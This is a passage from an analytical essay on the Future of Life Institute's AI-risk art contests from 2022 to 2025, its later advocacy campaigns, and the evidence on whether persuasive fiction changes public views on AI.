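Entrants to the Future of Life Institute's 2022 Worldbuilding Contest designed a world set in 2045. The institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page lists optimistic ground rules: AGI had existed for at least five years, the United States, the EU and China kept an uneasy balance of power, and there had been no major war or other global catastrophe. Each team wrote a timeline starting in 2022, two day-in-the-life short stories and answers to a list of questions, and added a piece of art, music or video. Teams had 250 words to explain how their world had kept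 AGI safe and under control, and Aguirre's essay is largely about why nobody can answer that question yet.

Some readers of the Future of Life Institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum found the rules implausible. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, which would rule out such an orderly 2045. Another worried that people would learn wrong assumptions from the stories. Someone who had helped set the rules replied that a rapid jump from AGI to superintelligence wasn't guaranteed, and that the aim was a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting". In the 2025 essay, Aguirre argues that AGI would lead to superintelligence, which is closer to the critics' view than to the contest's rules.

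FLI gave four reasons for the 2022 contest: to get people thinking more positively about the future, to find ideas for its policy work, to meet new collaborators and to improve its own messaging. It also warned that communicating risk through a vivid picture of disaster can make people react to the possibility of a bad outcome, whatever its probability, and turn against the technology. By 2025, FLI wanted people to turn against AGI. Its earlier worry still applies, because a person who opposes AGI after reading a frightening story may know no more than before about how likely the disaster is.

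For its 2024 Superintelligence Imagined contest, FLI asked entrants to explain what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. FLI had planned five prizes of $10,000, but added a $20,000 grand prize because the judges were so impressed by "Writing Doom", a short film by Suzy Shepherd. The film is set in a television writers' room, where the team has to make a superintelligence the villain of the next season. A newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning helps them work out why it would be dangerous. The setting lets the characters raise doubts that viewers are likely to have, and one judge praised the film for its different perspectives.

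| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Design a hopeful 2045 with AGI | Explain superintelligence and its dangers | Convey the essay's case against building AGI |
| Entries | 144 teams | More than 180 | More than 300 |
| Judging | Judges, with public feedback on finalists | Nine judges, one from FLI | Aguirre and colleagues at FLI |
| Prize money | Up to $100,000 | $70,000 | Over $100,000 |
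| Prize money per entry | Up to $694 | Up to $389 | About $330 to $410 |
| Who would spread the works | FLI, through a podcast series and other media work | FLI, on its website and social media | Entrants, following their own plans |

The 2022 figure is probably too high, because the prizes FLI listed in its announcement add up to at most $70,000, or about $490 a team, although the same post advertised a purse of more than $100,000. The money per entry hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so the larger purse came with more entries, not better odds or larger rewards for each entrant. FLI also asked for much less work than in 2022, when 352 people had to invent whole worlds.

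Eight of the nine judges in 2024 came from outside FLI, including Justin Liang, the head of compliance for Google's hardware division, and Emily Schwartz, a strategist who had handled communications for the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Some had connections to FLI. Schwartz had appeared on a panel with Aguirre that year, and Beatrice Erkers directs the Existential Hope program, which later received money from FLI, according to FLI's *2025 Grants*. But the judges were willing to criticize. Liang enjoyed Ctrl+Cmd, a game about running a technology company, but noticed problems that people who already share the designer's worries could easily miss. Nearly all technological progress in the game seemed to him to harm society, and he was unsure how its risks led to its harms.

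The judges also complained about length. One struggled to stay engaged with an 80-minute animated film, and another wanted a 34-minute film cut to 10 or 15. FLI probably had such entries in mind when it set the 20-minute limit in 2025.

In 2025, FLI also dropped accuracy as a criterion. The year before, it had asked for works consistent with the science of AI and warned that unrealistic risks were unlikely to make an audience take the issue seriously. It had also recommended some reading by people who doubt the danger, so that entrants could answer them. Entrants in 2025 instead had to show that they understood the essay. A work could repeat any mistake in the essay without losing marks under the stated criteria.

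FLI also passed much of the distribution to the entrants. In 2024, it promised to publish the winners on its contest page and share them on its own channels. Both mostly reach people who already follow an organization concerned with AI risk. An entrant with a following among teenagers or gamers can reach people FLI can't. Asking for distribution plans was therefore a reasonable experiment, but it made the results depend on entrants who might have no following.

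### The campaigns around the contest

The contest may have had benefits beyond the outreach that FLI gave as its purpose. Keep The Future Human advised every applicant to read the full essay, so a few hundred people may have come to know Aguirre's argument well. FLI openly hoped to find collaborators through a contest in 2022 and could have hoped for the same in 2025, though this is an inference.

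The contests have also led people to make things they otherwise wouldn't have. Dr Waku, a YouTuber who won a prize in 2024 for a video with the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition.

While the 2025 contest was running, FLI released the Superintelligence Statement, which Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*. The statement's signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The statement is narrower than the essay because it doesn't mention AGI, so someone who wants companies to build AGI but stop there could sign it. FLI has counted 134,015 signatures, but it has no comparable measure of the contest's reach.

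FLI published a poll with the statement. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that, because people who didn't choose the status quo could have been undecided, or could have wanted both light regulation and a race. The 64% figure is a better measure of public opposition, and it is still a clear majority.

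Aguirre also wrote "Control Inversion", a study arguing that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of giving it to their builders. The study develops the essay's argument about control, while the contest was meant to make the whole essay easier to understand.

FLI also funded media outside the contest. In 2025 it gave one grant to HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's company, for digital content about AI safety, and another to "Unmasking AI", a reporting project that FLI says it does not editorially control. Its Digital Media Accelerator supports online creators. Funding people who already have an audience avoids the contest's main difficulty, finding viewers for new work by unknown creators.

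In 2026, FLI turned to mass advertising and coalition politics. Chase Hardin, who handles its US communications, announced the Protect What's Human campaign in February. Hardin (2026) explains in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that FLI could spend up to $8 million on it, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. That is about 65 times what the contest's 24 prizes would have cost at the advertised rates. The advertisements praise the hands that built America and point out that a machine can't take pride in a day's work or teach a son right from wrong. The script Hardin quotes doesn't mention AGI or limits on computing power.

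FLI reused the essay's title, "Keep The Future Human", as the name of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. People from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, a labour federation, worked there on the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI published in March with 33 principles. The draft on FLI's page for the meeting, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), includes a ban on superintelligence in almost the same words as the October statement. It also calls for off-switches, review of highly autonomous systems before development, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

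Aguirre had proposed versions of all these. The draft omits his compute caps, even though oversight of computing power comes first among his four measures. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is much harder to rally people around than holding executives responsible for disasters, which makes sense to both a union official and a pastor. Child safety and "bot-or-not" labels on AI content take up more of the draft, though they have little to do with closing the gates to AGI. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the draft's supporters, who range from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to the Progressive Democrats of America.

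Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both spoke at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. FLI's *Communications* page reports that more than 650 people attended. The assembly was meant to persuade Congress to move faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, but the timing alone doesn't show that the assembly persuaded her.

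None of these campaigns appears to have used the winning works. Hardin's announcements don't mention them. The videos FLI features on its communications page, all from March to June 2026, include none of the grand prize winners, and the summaries of FLI's monthly newsletters don't mention the contest after December 2025. FLI did release a podcast episode in September 2026 about a short film on the AI race, the Future of Life Institute's *Visualizing Moloch*, but the episode's page doesn't connect the film to the contest.

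This was probably a missed opportunity, though an understandable one. A two-player board game about containing AGI wouldn't help much with an advertising campaign in Iowa about jobs and families. FLI could have used the explainer "Will AI Destroy Humanity?" more easily, for example by offering it to people who saw an advertisement and wanted to know what FLI proposes.

### Do works like these change minds?

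Nobody seems to have tested any of FLI's contest winners in a controlled experiment, and viewing figures are scarce. FLI gives none for "Writing Doom" on its contest page, although it lists more than 75 million combined views for two films about autonomous weapons among its proudest achievements. FLI evidently likes to report large audiences, so the missing figures are weak evidence that the contest works had smaller ones.

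The nearest controlled evidence comes from stories about other risks. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life in a future where a policy risk has come true. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, was about satellite cybersecurity. Some participants instead read an expert's short account of the same risk, and others used the system to write about an unrelated topic.

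The stories made both risks feel much closer than unrelated writing did, with effects of 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations. An effect of 0.90 puts the average participant above about 82% of the comparison group. The effects were smaller when compared with the expert's account, at 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

The stories had a less consistent effect on policy attitudes. They shifted attitudes on satellites by 0.54 standard deviations more than the expert's account did, and by 0.67 more than unrelated writing. For science funding, the differences were 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 difference was too small to distinguish from chance. People can therefore feel that a risk is close without changing their view of what the government should do about it, and FLI needs them to change that view too.

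These results are somewhat encouraging for the contest's games, which also let people take part, and less so for its explainer and short story. But participants in the experiments wrote about themselves, whereas every player of "The Choice Before Us" runs the same fictional company. Few people have firm opinions on satellite security, which may be why the stories swayed them so much. Views on AI are harder to shift if people have already heard a lot about it.

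*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) studies the relevant subject but has a weaker design. It reports on a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe if people develop advanced AI unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their views more, which fits FLI's hope of reaching newcomers.

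But a before-and-after survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from people's wish to agree with a speaker they have just heard. The audience had also chosen to attend, and its starting estimate of 50% suggests that many were already worried. People who come across a post on Instagram are a very different audience. The survey also can't show whether the new estimates lasted a week.

FLI could have run a better test cheaply. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answer questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles, and different groups read different packets. A similar study using the five grand prize works, with an unrelated game for comparison, would have shown which works changed people's opinions. A few hundred participants per work would have been enough to detect an effect of about a quarter of a standard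 deviation. A follow-up a month later would have made the study even more useful.

The poll that FLI published with the Superintelligence Statement suggests that its audience is receptive, but it can't show the contest's effect because it came out before entries opened.

In research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, the public ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, behind job losses and harm to relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). FLI's 2026 advertisements are about work and family, which people already care about. The contest's entrants had a harder job because they had to make people care about AGI.

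FLI's own polls are less informative about this than they look. In February 2026, it asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements, according to its poll page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, got 83%. Few people were likely to prefer the opposite, and someone can agree with the principle without supporting a compute cap or a treaty with China.

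### Paying for a message

Even if the works persuade people, one can object that FLI shouldn't pay artists to take one side of a disputed question. Experts disagree about how soon AGI will arrive, whether people could control it and whether Aguirre's remedies would work. A 20-minute game or film has to leave out most of this disagreement, and a prize for conveying one essay gives its maker little reason to include more. The audience may not know that the work was made for a prize. This matters more for art than for an opinion article, because readers expect an article to argue for a position, but a good story can make them stop checking whether it does.

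FLI would probably reply that the other side has far more money. Hardin complains in the campaign announcement that political committees funded by technology companies are spending heavily against regulation. FLI could add that every popular account of a policy simplifies it, and that anyone who wants the full argument can read the essay for free. This is a good defence of taking sides but a weaker one of leaving things out. In 2024, FLI asked for accuracy and recommended opposing views while still running a contest about the dangers of superintelligence, and it could easily have kept those two rules in 2025.

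Companies that build AI also sponsor stories. Google backed the Future Vision XPRIZE, a 2026 competition for hopeful films about technology, which drew over 2,500 entries, about eight times as many as FLI's 2025 contest. "The Gifted" won, and Google published its trailer that September in *The Gifted wins Future Vision XPRIZE* (2026). The competition's theme resembles that of FLI's 2022 contest, when FLI complained that the media showed mostly dystopias.

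A hopeful film looks less like advocacy than a game about compute limits does, because its makers don't have to defend any law. But Google, one of the companies racing to build AGI, benefits if audiences associate advanced technology with a bright future.
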